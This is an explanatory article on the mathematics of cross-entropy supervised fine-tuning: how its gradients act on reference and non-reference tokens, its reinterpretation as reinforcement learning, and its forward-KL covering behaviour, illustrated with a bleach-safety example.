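# What cross-entropy fine-tuning on reference responses rewards and what it leaves unpenalised

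## How supervised fine-tuning scores a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to answer prompts by imitating examples. It starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue many kinds of text but often fails to answer a plain question. Developers collect prompts, pair each one with a response they would like to see, called the *reference response*, and adjust the model until it gives those responses a high probability.

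An exercise in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, shows how supervised fine-tuning changes a model with one billion parameters. At first, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed formatting. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model to make a score, called the loss, as small as possible. SFT uses the cross-entropy loss, as pretraining does, which measures how much probability the model gives to the reference response. People disagree about whether this loss also does anything about responses that developers do not want, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a model computes probabilities.

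### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary is large: 202,048 tokens in the case of Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta describes in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). At each step the model takes the prefix (the prompt plus whatever part of the response already exists) and computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called the softmax turns the whole set into probabilities:

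$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the entire vocabulary. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit to 3 changes the probabilities to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second and third tokens become less likely even though their logits are unchanged, because the probabilities must add up to one. No token's probability is ever exactly zero, since $e^{z}$ is positive for every finite logit.

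A response is a string of tokens, and the model produces it one token at a time. Its probability is therefore a product with one factor per token, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets out:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ its tokens in order. Each factor is the probability that the model gives to one token after reading the prompt and all the tokens before it. If a reference response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the response as a whole has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1.

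### The cross-entropy loss

The loss is minus the logarithm of that product. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, it splits into one term per token:

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x) = -\log q_1 - \log q_2 - \cdots - \log q_T$$

where $y$ is now the reference response, and $q_1$ to $q_T$ are the probabilities of its tokens, the factors in the product above. For the three-token response the terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and the loss is 2.30 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The third token, to which the model gave only a quarter of the probability, accounts for about 60 per cent of the total. A model that gave every reference token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. Scoring whole responses and scoring them token by token come to the same thing, as *Select and Improve* (2026) notes. Training software often divides the sum by the number of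 tokens, which here gives 0.77. It then shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which it works out from the loss's gradient.

The formula contains only one probability per position, that of the reference token. The other 202,047 tokens in a vocabulary the size of Muse Glimmer's enter only through the denominator of the softmax, and the formula has no term for how good or bad a choice any of them would have been.

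### Which tokens count

The prefixes in the formula all come from the reference response. When the training software computes the probability of the third token, it puts the reference's first two tokens before it, even if the model would have written different ones. This is called *teacher forcing*. In the example, the model gave the first reference token a probability of 0.5, so when generating its own response it would start with a different token half the time, and this example doesn't train it to continue from those other tokens. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, credit teacher forcing with making SFT efficient and stable, but object that it leaves no room for exploration. They add that biased or unsafe outputs may persist after SFT. Both criticisms need independent support, because they use them to motivate their own competing method, which rewards a model for writing something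 close in meaning to the reference.

Developers usually leave the prompt out of the loss too. The model still reads the prompt tokens but isn't scored on predicting them, because its job is to answer users, not imitate them. For example, the training code for a cardiology model in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives every system and user token a mask value of −100, which removes those tokens from the gradient. When a conversation has several turns, some developers train only on the assistant's last turn and others train on every assistant turn, according to the RLHF Book.

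The masked share grows when models use tools. In *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) mask tool outputs along with system and user messages. Of the 44.5 billion tokens in their SFT data, 27.0 billion contribute to the loss, and most of these come from long responses. Mathematics and coding-agent examples make up 18.8 per cent of the samples but 49.1 per cent of the tokens that contribute to the loss. A dataset can therefore look like a broad mixture by number of examples even when most of its training signal comes from long reasoning.

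### Where the reference responses come from

People originally wrote the reference responses. According to the RLHF Book, human-written datasets with as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results soon after ChatGPT's release, but large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. In a synthetic dataset, another model, usually a stronger one, writes the responses. Chang and colleagues combined 17 public datasets instead of commissioning human writing, and several of those datasets contain responses from models such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B.

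Reference responses can also come from the model itself. In rejection sampling, developers sample many responses from the model, keep the good ones and fine-tune on those. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes how the makers of DeepSeek-R1 did this partway through training, using the best outputs of a version already trained with reinforcement learning.

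Developers apply their judgement about good and bad when they select the responses, before anyone computes a loss. For Muse Glimmer, Meta collected *trajectories* (complete records of reasoning, tool use and answers) from a larger model, Muse Spark, and kept those whose reward exceeded a threshold. The team also removed trajectories that revealed the larger model's name, so that the smaller one would not take on its identity. By contrast, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of six open models, describes fine-tuning on trajectories from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 with no check on correctness during the phase when the learning rate stayed constant. Cross-entropy fine-tuning on such a set trains the model to reproduce incorrect trajectories as well as correct ones, because any response in the data counts as a reference.

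### The place of SFT in training

SFT comes after pretraining and uses far less data. DeepSeek pretrained the two models in its V4 series on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), several hundred times the size of Amazon's fine-tuning set. Training on comparisons or rewards usually follows SFT.

Developers also use *preference pairs*, which are two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or a model has judged better. Plain SFT never trains on the worse one, called the *rejected response*. Reinforcement learning (RL) is further from imitation, because the model generates its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Responses sampled from the model during training are *on-policy* data, and responses from people or other models are *off-policy*. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes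 the two methods in similar terms and likens SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a system copies an expert's actions without a reward signal.

In 2026 developers still treat SFT as the normal starting point. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls the sequence of SFT, RL and on-policy distillation the "standard paradigm". In on-policy distillation, the model writes a response and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for each token, so training doesn't rely on prefixes that someone else wrote. Muse Glimmer went through the same three stages, but with distillation before RL. DeepSeek used a longer process for its main V4 models: it fine-tuned separate specialists for different domains, trained each with RL, and then distilled more than ten of them into a single model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar design with twelve specialists.

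The order of SFT and RL is not fixed, though. The K2-Horizon developers applied SFT after RL for three of their models and used no RL for two others. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports adding short SFT stages between its small model's RL runs because continued RL had become unstable. It warns that SFT can also pull a model away from the text it would naturally produce and make its sampled responses less coherent.

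Researchers disagree about how much SFT contributes to a finished model. Chang and colleagues argue that it builds capability and is more than a warm-up for RL. After SFT alone, their model scored 90.8 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, against 84.2 for the official release built on the same base model, but it did worse on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (68.2 against 73.9). *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews research in which SFT has a narrower role, establishing output conventions and first behaviours, while RL generalises more strongly. It also cites evidence that, of two checkpoints given identical RL, the one that scored better after SFT can end up weaker.

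A finished chatbot's behaviour doesn't clearly show what the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss does, because the chatbot has usually been through several kinds of training and its good or bad habits may come from any of them. Closed laboratories also disclose little about their training stages. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic sums up what came after pretraining as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning", and OpenAI attributes its models' reasoning to reinforcement learning. Evidence about SFT on its own therefore comes mostly from open models, which researchers can fine-tune and measure before any later training.

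### One prompt and three answers

Suppose a user asks whether to mix bleach and vinegar to clean a bathroom. The reference answer in the training data is "No, the mixture releases chlorine gas, which can damage your lungs." A harmless paraphrase would be "Don't do that, because the two together give off a toxic gas." A harmful answer would be "Yes, they clean better together."

Only the probability of the reference answer appears in the loss. Suppose two models both give that answer a probability of 0.1. The first gives the paraphrase 0.6 and the harmful answer 0.001, while the second gives the paraphrase 0.001 and the harmful answer 0.6. (Real sentences have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) Both models have a loss of 2.30 on this example, even though the second would tell most users to mix the chemicals.

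Some conclude from cases like this that the loss has no mechanism against undesired outputs. Others point out that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so raising the probability of the reference answer must lower the total probability of the others. They argue that the loss pushes down all the alternatives, and that its defect is doing so without regard to how bad each one is. But the fixed total doesn't determine which answers lose the most probability, or whether a particular bad answer loses any. It is even compatible with the claim that SFT makes rejected responses more likely.

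Researchers can derive from the loss which way a training step pushes each logit and what a model that fitted the data perfectly would look like. Real training stops well short of a perfect fit, and training on one example changes a model's behaviour on others, so researchers also measure probabilities directly. They take a response that was never in the training data, such as the rejected one in a preference pair, and track its probability as SFT proceeds. But a response can become ten times more likely and still be too rare for users to see, so they also need to examine what fine-tuned models write and do, including on prompts unlike those in the training set.

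A bad habit in a model's outputs may come from the reference responses rather than the loss, and the outputs alone don't show which. Researchers can help separate the two by training the same model on the same data and changing only the loss. If the result differs, the change in loss caused the difference.

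## What the loss pushes up and down at a single token

At a single position in a reference response, the loss is $-\log p_r$, where $p_r$ is the probability of the reference token. Training changes $p_r$ only through the logits, so whether the loss acts on a harmful token depends on how the loss changes with that token's logit.

### The gradient at every logit

Writing out the softmax inside the logarithm gives

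$$L = -\log p_r = -z_r + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The reference token's logit $z_r$ appears on its own and again inside the sum. Every other logit appears only inside the sum. When any logit $z_i$ rises slightly, the logarithm of the sum rises at the rate $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$. The derivatives are therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_r} = p_r - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

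The gradient for each logit is that token's probability, with one subtracted for the reference token. Gradient descent moves each logit the opposite way, so with a step size of $\eta$ the reference logit rises by $\eta(1-p_r)$ and every other logit falls by $\eta p_i$. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) also states, as a proposition, that a training step directly raises the reference token's logit and lowers the competing ones.

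The falls add up to exactly the rise, because the other tokens share a total probability of $1-p_r$. The loss divides this downward push among them in proportion to their probabilities alone. A token with a probability of 0.5 is pushed down 500 times as hard as one with a probability of 0.001, even if the rarer token would begin a dangerous answer and the more common one a good paraphrase. The total push also shrinks as training succeeds. Once the reference token has a probability of 0.99, only 0.01 of downward push remains for the rest of the vocabulary.

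### Whether this counts as a penalty

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) propose combining the cross-entropy loss with a penalty for rejected responses. They say the penalty is necessary because cross-entropy alone applies "no direct penalty or compensation" to the logits of tokens other than the reference, a point they credit to a 2017 paper by Lin and colleagues. They write cross-entropy as a sum over the vocabulary, in which each token's log-probability is multiplied by a label. The label is 1 for the reference token and 0 for all the others, so only the reference token's term remains.

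The claim is correct about the value of the loss, which depends only on the reference token's probability. Taken literally, though, it is wrong about logits. The derivative of the loss with respect to a non-answer token's logit is $p_i$, which is always positive, so each training step lowers that logit. Cross-entropy has no direct penalty if "direct" means a term that targets a specific token and lowers it because it is bad, but it does have one if any downward force on a logit counts, since it applies that force to every token except the reference.

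Hong and colleagues go further and argue that, because nothing penalises rejected responses, the log-probabilities of the tokens in those responses increase along with those of the chosen ones. The gradient at a single position doesn't support this conclusion by itself, since it pushes the logits of the unchosen tokens down. Their probabilities can still rise, but only if the rest of the distribution meets a certain condition, or if training on one prefix changes the model's output at another.

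### One training step on four tokens

This example returns to the question about mixing bleach and vinegar, but covers only the first token of the answer. We assume a vocabulary of four tokens: "No", which starts the reference answer; "Don't", which starts the harmless paraphrase; "Yes", which starts the harmful answer; and "seven", which is nonsense here. We also assume that training can change each logit freely, and we take one step of size 1, which is large but makes the changes easy to see.

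| First token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (reference) | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.44 |
| "Don't" (harmless) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| "Yes" (harmful) | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| "seven" (nonsense) | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.09 |

Each probability in the last column is the old probability times $e$ raised to the change in its logit, divided by the sum of these products so that the column adds up to one. The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.81.

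In practice, the step does make the harmful token, "Yes", less likely, but it lowers the probability of the harmless paraphrase, "Don't", the most. "Don't" loses 40 per cent of its probability, "Yes" 18 per cent and "seven" 10 per cent. Among answers that don't start with "No", the share starting with "Yes" therefore rises from 25 to 29 per cent.

If we swap the probabilities of "Don't" and "Yes", the harmful token starts at 0.50 and the harmless one at 0.20. The loss is still 1.61 before the step and 0.81 after it. The harmful token now gets the strongest downward push and falls to 0.30, but only because it was the model's most likely output. Cross-entropy works best against undesired tokens that the model already produces often.

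For any two non-reference tokens $i$ and $j$, each step changes the gap between their logits by $-\eta(p_i - p_j)$, so the more likely token always loses ground to the less likely one. Each step therefore makes the alternatives more equal, besides moving probability to the reference. If the pretrained model already gave acceptable alternatives more probability than unacceptable ones, these steps narrow that gap.

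Treating the logits as free is a simplification, because a real model computes them all from shared parameters. The proportions in the table can still occur in a network. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training examples change a network's predictions, analyses a simplified model in which a linear layer turns a feature vector into logits. If training changes only that layer, a step on this example moves the four logits in the table's proportions, multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector. Changes to the other layers affect other prompts and prefixes, where the push can have a different sign.

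### When an unmentioned token becomes more likely

A falling logit doesn't guarantee a falling probability, because a probability depends on all the logits. The log-probability of token $i$ is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and for a small step that logarithm changes by the average of all the logit changes, weighted by probability:

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j \, \Delta z_j$$

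*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, writes this in matrix form as one of three factors in the effect of a training step. The other two are the gradient and a measure of how strongly training on one prompt affects the logits for another. This last factor drops out with free logits and a single prompt.

Substituting the logit changes from above, the weighted average comes to $\eta(p_r - \sum_j p_j^2)$. For a token other than the reference this leaves

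$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta \left( \sum_j p_j^2 - p_r - p_i \right)$$

So a small step makes an unmentioned token more likely if the sum of all the tokens' squared probabilities exceeds that token's probability plus the reference token's. The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. It is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and close to 0 when thousands of tokens share it.

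The condition holds when the model is confident in a token other than the reference. Suppose the model gives "Don't" a probability of 0.90, and the reference "No" and the harmful "Yes" 0.05 each. The squares add up to 0.815, well above the combined 0.10 for "No" and "Yes". One step of size 1 raises the logit of "No" by 0.95, lowers that of "Don't" by 0.90 and lowers that of "Yes" by 0.05. The new probabilities are about 0.24 for "No", 0.67 for "Don't" and 0.09 for "Yes". The probability of "Yes" rises by three quarters even though its logit falls, because the softmax denominator shrinks proportionally much more than the numerator for "Yes". After this training step on a safe answer, the model opens safely 91 per cent of the time, down from 95 per cent.

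If training continues on the same example, the harm reverses. "Yes" slips to 0.086 after the second step, and after the fifth it is at 0.043, below where it started. Some limits on the effect hold in general:

- The likeliest alternative to the reference never rises, since the sum of squares can't exceed that token's probability plus the reference token's.
- No alternative can rise once the reference token has a probability of at least one half. The sum of squares is then at most $p_r^2 + (1-p_r)^2$, which is no greater than $p_r$.
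- A larger step gives an alternative less of a rise than the small-step formula predicts, and can turn the rise into a fall.

The nonsense token "seven" in the four-token example shows the last of these. The squared probabilities add up to 0.34, while "No" and "seven" together have a probability of 0.30, so the formula predicts a slight rise for "seven". With a step size of 0.1, its probability rises from 0.1000 to about 0.1003, then starts to fall at the next step. With a step size of 1, it falls to 0.09 on the first step.

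A third token's probability therefore rises mostly early in training, on references to which the model assigns low probability. The rise also requires one other token to have high probability, as when the pretrained model nearly always uses one stock phrase where the reference uses another. If the reference token instead has a probability of 0.05 and 950 other tokens share the rest equally, the squared probabilities add up to about 0.003 and every alternative becomes less likely.

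An explicit penalty can target a particular bad token, but it also changes the probabilities of other tokens, for the same reason. In the three-token example, suppose we reverse the cross-entropy gradient for "Yes" and take a step of size 1. "Yes" drops from 0.05 to below 0.01, but "No" also drops, from 0.05 to 0.02, and "Don't" rises to 0.97. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* calls this shift of probability towards already dominant tokens the squeezing effect. *SPS* (2026), which studies the effect in reinforcement learning, likewise attributes it to softmax normalisation.

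### Cross-entropy as a reward for exact matches

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrite supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient method from reinforcement learning, which gives another way to examine what the loss favours. A policy gradient method moves the model's parameters along the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability, multiplied by that response's reward, so a response with zero reward contributes nothing.

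They start from the ordinary gradient, $-\nabla \log P(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the reference response. They express it as a sum over all possible responses, with an indicator that is 1 for the reference and 0 for everything else. Then they multiply and divide each term by the model's probability for that response, which turns the sum into an average over responses that the model itself would write:

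$$\nabla L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{P(y \mid x)} \; r(y) \; \nabla \log P(y \mid x) \right], \qquad r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Read this way, SFT gives a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference, weighted by one over the probability the model assigns to that reference. A harmless paraphrase and an answer that tells the user to mix the chemicals both get a reward of 0. The loss therefore doesn't rank the alternatives, which agrees with the analysis of the logits.

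The weight compensates for how rarely the model would sample the reference response. If that response has a probability of 0.01, about 100 of 10,000 sampled responses would match it. Each match would have a weight of 100 and the other 9,900 responses would have a weight of zero, so the average weight over the whole sample is 1. Nobody samples these responses during SFT, because the training software computes the gradient directly from the reference. Wu and colleagues say they use the reinforcement learning form only for theoretical analysis.

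Averaging over the training data instead of the model's own responses gives a simpler description. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats SFT as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset, with the advantage set to 1 for every reference token. (The advantage is the amount by which an action beats the average action at that point.) *Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for references written by a teacher model, and says that every token gets "uniform, positive credit". Giving each reference token a credit of 1 produces the same gradient as giving a reward of 1 weighted by one over the probability, but the two descriptions average over different sets of responses.

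SFT gives constant credit, so no advantage is ever negative. When reinforcement learning compares several responses to a prompt, those that are worse than average get a negative advantage, and training directly lowers their probability. Li, He and colleagues give a general formula in which every token in the vocabulary can have its own positive or negative coefficient. Plain SFT sets the coefficient to 1 for the reference token and 0 for all the others. Several newer methods replace the 1 with some other number, but as long as it isn't negative, they can only strengthen or weaken the push towards the reference.

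This matters most for mistakes in the data. If a reference response contains a wrong number, the loss raises the probability of that number just as it does for the words around it, and lowers the probability of the right number along with the other alternatives.

### How large the gradients are

Wu and colleagues conclude from the weight of one over the probability that the gradient becomes "excessively large" when the model gives a reference a low probability, and that this makes training unstable and generalisation worse. But the push on the reference logit is $1 - p$, which never exceeds 1, however unlikely the reference is. The length of the logit gradient over the whole vocabulary never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

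The weight can be very large even when the gradient is not. A reference response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, so its weight in the formula is more than $10^{30}$. But the formula also multiplies this weight by the probability of sampling the response, and the two cancel. At each of the 100 positions, the loss pushes the reference token's logit up with a strength of 0.5 and pushes the other logits down with a combined strength of 0.5.

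For comparison, suppose training maximised expected reward, with a reward of 1 for producing the reference token, 0 for any other token, and no extra weight. The expected reward is then the probability $p$ of the reference token, and its derivative with respect to the reference logit is $p(1-p)$.

| Probability of the reference token | Push under cross-entropy | Push under a plain expected reward |
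|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

At a probability of 0.01, the cross-entropy push is 100 times as large as the push under the expected reward. This ratio, $1/p$, has no upper limit, but it grows because the expected-reward push shrinks towards zero while the cross-entropy push levels off just below 1. "Excessively large" is therefore fair relative to reinforcement learning with this reward but misleading in absolute terms. Wu and colleagues also train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so the overall scale of the push matters less than how it varies from token to token.

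The two objectives differ in how the push on a reference token varies with its probability. Under cross-entropy, a reference token at 0.01 gets about ten times the push of one at 0.90. Under the expected reward, it gets about a ninth as much as the one at 0.90. Cross-entropy therefore pushes hardest on reference tokens with low probability, which fits Wu and colleagues' measurements. On the training set, SFT mainly raised the probabilities of the least likely reference tokens, while those of the most likely ones barely changed.

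Whether that is a fault depends on why the reference token was unlikely. Li, He and colleagues distinguish two cases. The model may be uncertain, in which case the reference supplies something new, or it may be confident in a sensible alternative, in which case the reference may be noise or just a different wording. The push on the reference logit is the same in both cases, but the side effects on other tokens differ. In the bleach example, a harmful third token can gain probability when the model strongly favours one rival to the reference, but not when the probability is spread thinly.

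Zhu and colleagues have a related worry that SFT can move the model a long way when the data differ from what it would normally write. This doesn't require a large gradient, because a bounded push on a logit can change a small probability by a large factor. In the two worked examples, one step multiplied the reference token's probability by 2.2 and by 4.8. Zhu and colleagues' method stops the gradient for a token once its probability has risen by a set margin, typically 20 or 28 per cent, above its value under a recent version of the model.

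### The theory behind Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues propose to cancel the weight by multiplying each reference token's loss by that token's own probability. They call the result Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). During the gradient calculation the software treats the multiplier as a constant, so it scales the push without adding a term of its own. Since the gradient of $-\log p$ is $-\nabla p / p$, multiplying by $p$ leaves

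$$\nabla L_{\text{DFT}} = -\nabla p$$

DFT therefore maximises the probability of each reference token, whereas cross-entropy maximises its logarithm. DFT's push on the reference logit is $p(1-p)$, as shown in the last column of the table.

The match with reinforcement learning is exact only for a single token. The expected reward for reproducing a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, which is 0.1 for the three-token response with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Wu and colleagues use a token-by-token version of DFT that instead maximises the sum of these probabilities, here 1.55. This sum is the expected number of correct guesses if the model guessed each token of the reference in turn, given the correct earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues chose this version mainly because the probabilities of whole responses are too small to work with numerically.

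DFT changes less for undesired outputs than its motivation might suggest. It multiplies every logit's push by the same number, $p_r$, so the other logits still fall in proportion to their probabilities, and the condition for an unmentioned token's probability to rise stays the same. In the example with the confident rival, DFT makes the first step 20 times smaller but keeps its direction, so the harmful token still gains probability. DFT changes which reference tokens the model learns from most, but it contains no more information about bad answers than cross-entropy does. With DFT, the model also learns little from references to which it assigns very low probability, which may be why DFT helped with mathematics but hurt factual recall in the paper's tests.

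### Inferring a reward from the demonstrations

The rewards so far came from rewriting the gradient. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from examples of good behaviour and looks for a reward that would make this behaviour the best choice. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT is a special case of one such method, inverse soft Q-learning, and conclude that a fine-tuned model contains a reward for every token, including tokens that never appeared in the training data. If that reward were reliable, the model would contain more information about undesired outputs than the SFT loss seems to provide.

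The proof treats each logit as a value $Q(s, a)$, the long-run worth of writing token $a$ after prefix $s$. The logarithm of the softmax denominator plays the part of $V(s)$, the worth of the prefix itself, so a token's log-probability is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. A token's worth is also its immediate reward plus the worth of the longer prefix that it creates. Combining the two gives

$$\log P(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

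The $V$ terms cancel except at the ends when summed over a response, so the inverse soft Q-learning objective reduces to the sum of the reference tokens' log-probabilities, which SFT maximises.

The result requires that later rewards count as much as earlier ones, without discounting, that each token lead to exactly one new prefix, which is true of text, and that the method add no further regularisation of the reward. Even then, the demonstrations determine the reward only up to *shaping*. If each prefix is assigned an amount, adding the new prefix's amount to the reward and subtracting the old prefix's amount doesn't change which behaviour is best. Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model's behaviour, but that theorem requires a strongly convex regulariser, which the equivalence with SFT doesn't supply.

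There is some evidence that the inferred reward is useful. The researchers score each token by how much its log-probability grew between a checkpoint halfway through SFT and the end. In one example, they changed the multiplier in a correct answer about overtime pay from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit got a low score. They then trained four models further on these scores. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, GPT-4o preferred the new models' answers to those of the SFT models 57 to 67 per cent of the time. When the researchers used the final log-probabilities without subtracting the checkpoint's, this fell to between 44 and 51 per cent, which they attribute partly to a bias towards short answers. None of these tests measured harmful outputs.

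The free-logit example is a reason for caution there. Over the first step, the log-probability of "Yes" rises by 0.56 and that of "Don't" falls by 0.29. Between the second step and the fifth, both fall, but "Yes" falls less (0.69 against 1.22). This happens because each step tends to make the alternatives more equal. A real network can do better, as the overtime example suggests, because it carries over what it has learned from other examples.

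Summed over a complete response, the inferred reward equals the response's log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it ranks responses to that prompt exactly as the fine-tuned model does. The two models that gave the reference answer about bleach a probability of 0.1 had the same loss, but one gave the harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.6. The reward inferred from the first model ranks the harmful answer far below the reference, and the reward inferred from the second ranks it above. Any correct judgement about the harmful answer must therefore come from something other than the loss on this example, such as pretraining or the other examples in the dataset.

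## What the loss asks for over whole responses

Most prompts have many acceptable answers, and a person who wrote one reference response could easily have written another. The source of the references, whether a group of annotators or a larger model, therefore acts like a probability distribution $S(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The training set is a sample from $S$, and the question is which model $P$ has the lowest possible loss on such samples.

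### Matching the source

Averaged over many references to the same prompt, the cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y S(y \mid x) \log P(y \mid x) = H(S) + \sum_y S(y \mid x) \log \frac{S(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

The first part, $H(S)$, is the entropy of the source. It measures how varied the references are, and training can't change it. The second part is the *forward KL divergence* from the source to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model gives every response the same probability as the source. Minimising cross-entropy over many references is therefore the same as minimising the forward KL divergence. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) start from this equivalence when they criticise the loss in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*.

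With unlimited references and a flexible enough model, the optimal model reproduces the source's distribution of responses. It gives zero probability to any response the source never writes, so in this ideal case cross-entropy eliminates undesired outputs that are absent from the source. If 5 per cent of the source's responses are harmful, 5 per cent of the optimal model's responses will be harmful too.

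Filtering the reference responses changes the distribution that the loss trains the model to match. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on rewarded responses is cross-entropy training towards a reweighted source, in which each response's share is proportional to its old share times its reward. Suppose five in every hundred references are harmful, and a filter removes four of those five and keeps all the good ones. One of the remaining 96 is harmful, so the model that minimises the new loss gives a harmful response about 1 per cent of the time.

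### The price of misplaced probability

Now suppose a model falls short of the optimum in one specific way. It puts a share $e$ of its probability on responses that the source never writes, and divides the rest in the right proportions. Every reference then has $1-e$ times its proper probability, and the forward KL divergence is

$$\sum_y S(y \mid x) \log \frac{S(y \mid x)}{(1-e)\,S(y \mid x)} = -\ln(1-e)$$

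| Share off the references | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.001 |
| 1 per cent | 0.010 |
| 10 per cent | 0.105 |
| 50 per cent | 0.693 |
| 99 per cent | 4.605 |

When a model puts probability on responses outside the reference distribution, the loss rises by an amount that depends only on how much probability they get. Putting 1 per cent there adds 0.01 nats, whether the responses are harmless paraphrases or tell people to mix bleach and vinegar. If the remaining probability is in the wrong proportions, that adds a separate amount to the loss.

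The last row comes from an argument about image models. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, consider a mixture that draws from an excellent model 1 per cent of the time and from white noise otherwise. Nearly all its samples are noise, but its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats below that of the excellent model. Even on 32-by-32 images, real models can differ by thousands of nats. A 500-token text response with an average loss of one nat per token has a total loss of 500 nats, so adding 4.61 nats would raise it by less than 1 per cent.

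Training would still change such a language model. Suppose all the good responses start with the same token and the worthless ones start with others. The whole 4.61-nat penalty then falls on the first token, because teacher forcing supplies a good prefix after that and the model continues normally. The average loss per token looks normal, but the gradient on the first reference token's logit has magnitude 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. This gradient shrinks as the model puts less probability on the worthless responses, even if the probability that remains is dangerous.

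### Covering and seeking

Few models can match their source exactly, so it matters which mismatches the loss penalises most. Suppose a prompt has one bad answer and two equally good ones, and the source gives each good answer half the time. A broad model assigns a probability of 0.45 to each good answer and 0.10 to the bad one. A narrow model assigns 0.99 to one good answer, 0.01 to the other, and 0 to the bad one.

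The *reverse KL divergence* swaps the roles of the two distributions, so it averages over the model's own responses instead of the source's:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{S(y \mid x)}$$

A third measure, the *total variation distance*, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions and lies between 0 and 1.

| Model | Good answers | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
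|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| Narrow | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

For the forward figures, the source's probability of giving the bad answer is zero. That would make the broad model's reverse divergence infinite, so the reverse figures use a probability of one in a million.

Forward KL is much lower for the broad model, even though that model gives bad answers a tenth of the time and the narrow one never does. The second good answer has half the weight in the average, and the narrow model gives it only a fiftieth of the probability the source does. The penalty on that answer, before weighting, is ln 50, or 3.91 nats. Spreading probability over everything the source might write avoids such penalties with the least added loss, even if some of the probability falls on other responses. This is what people mean when they call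 forward KL *covering*.

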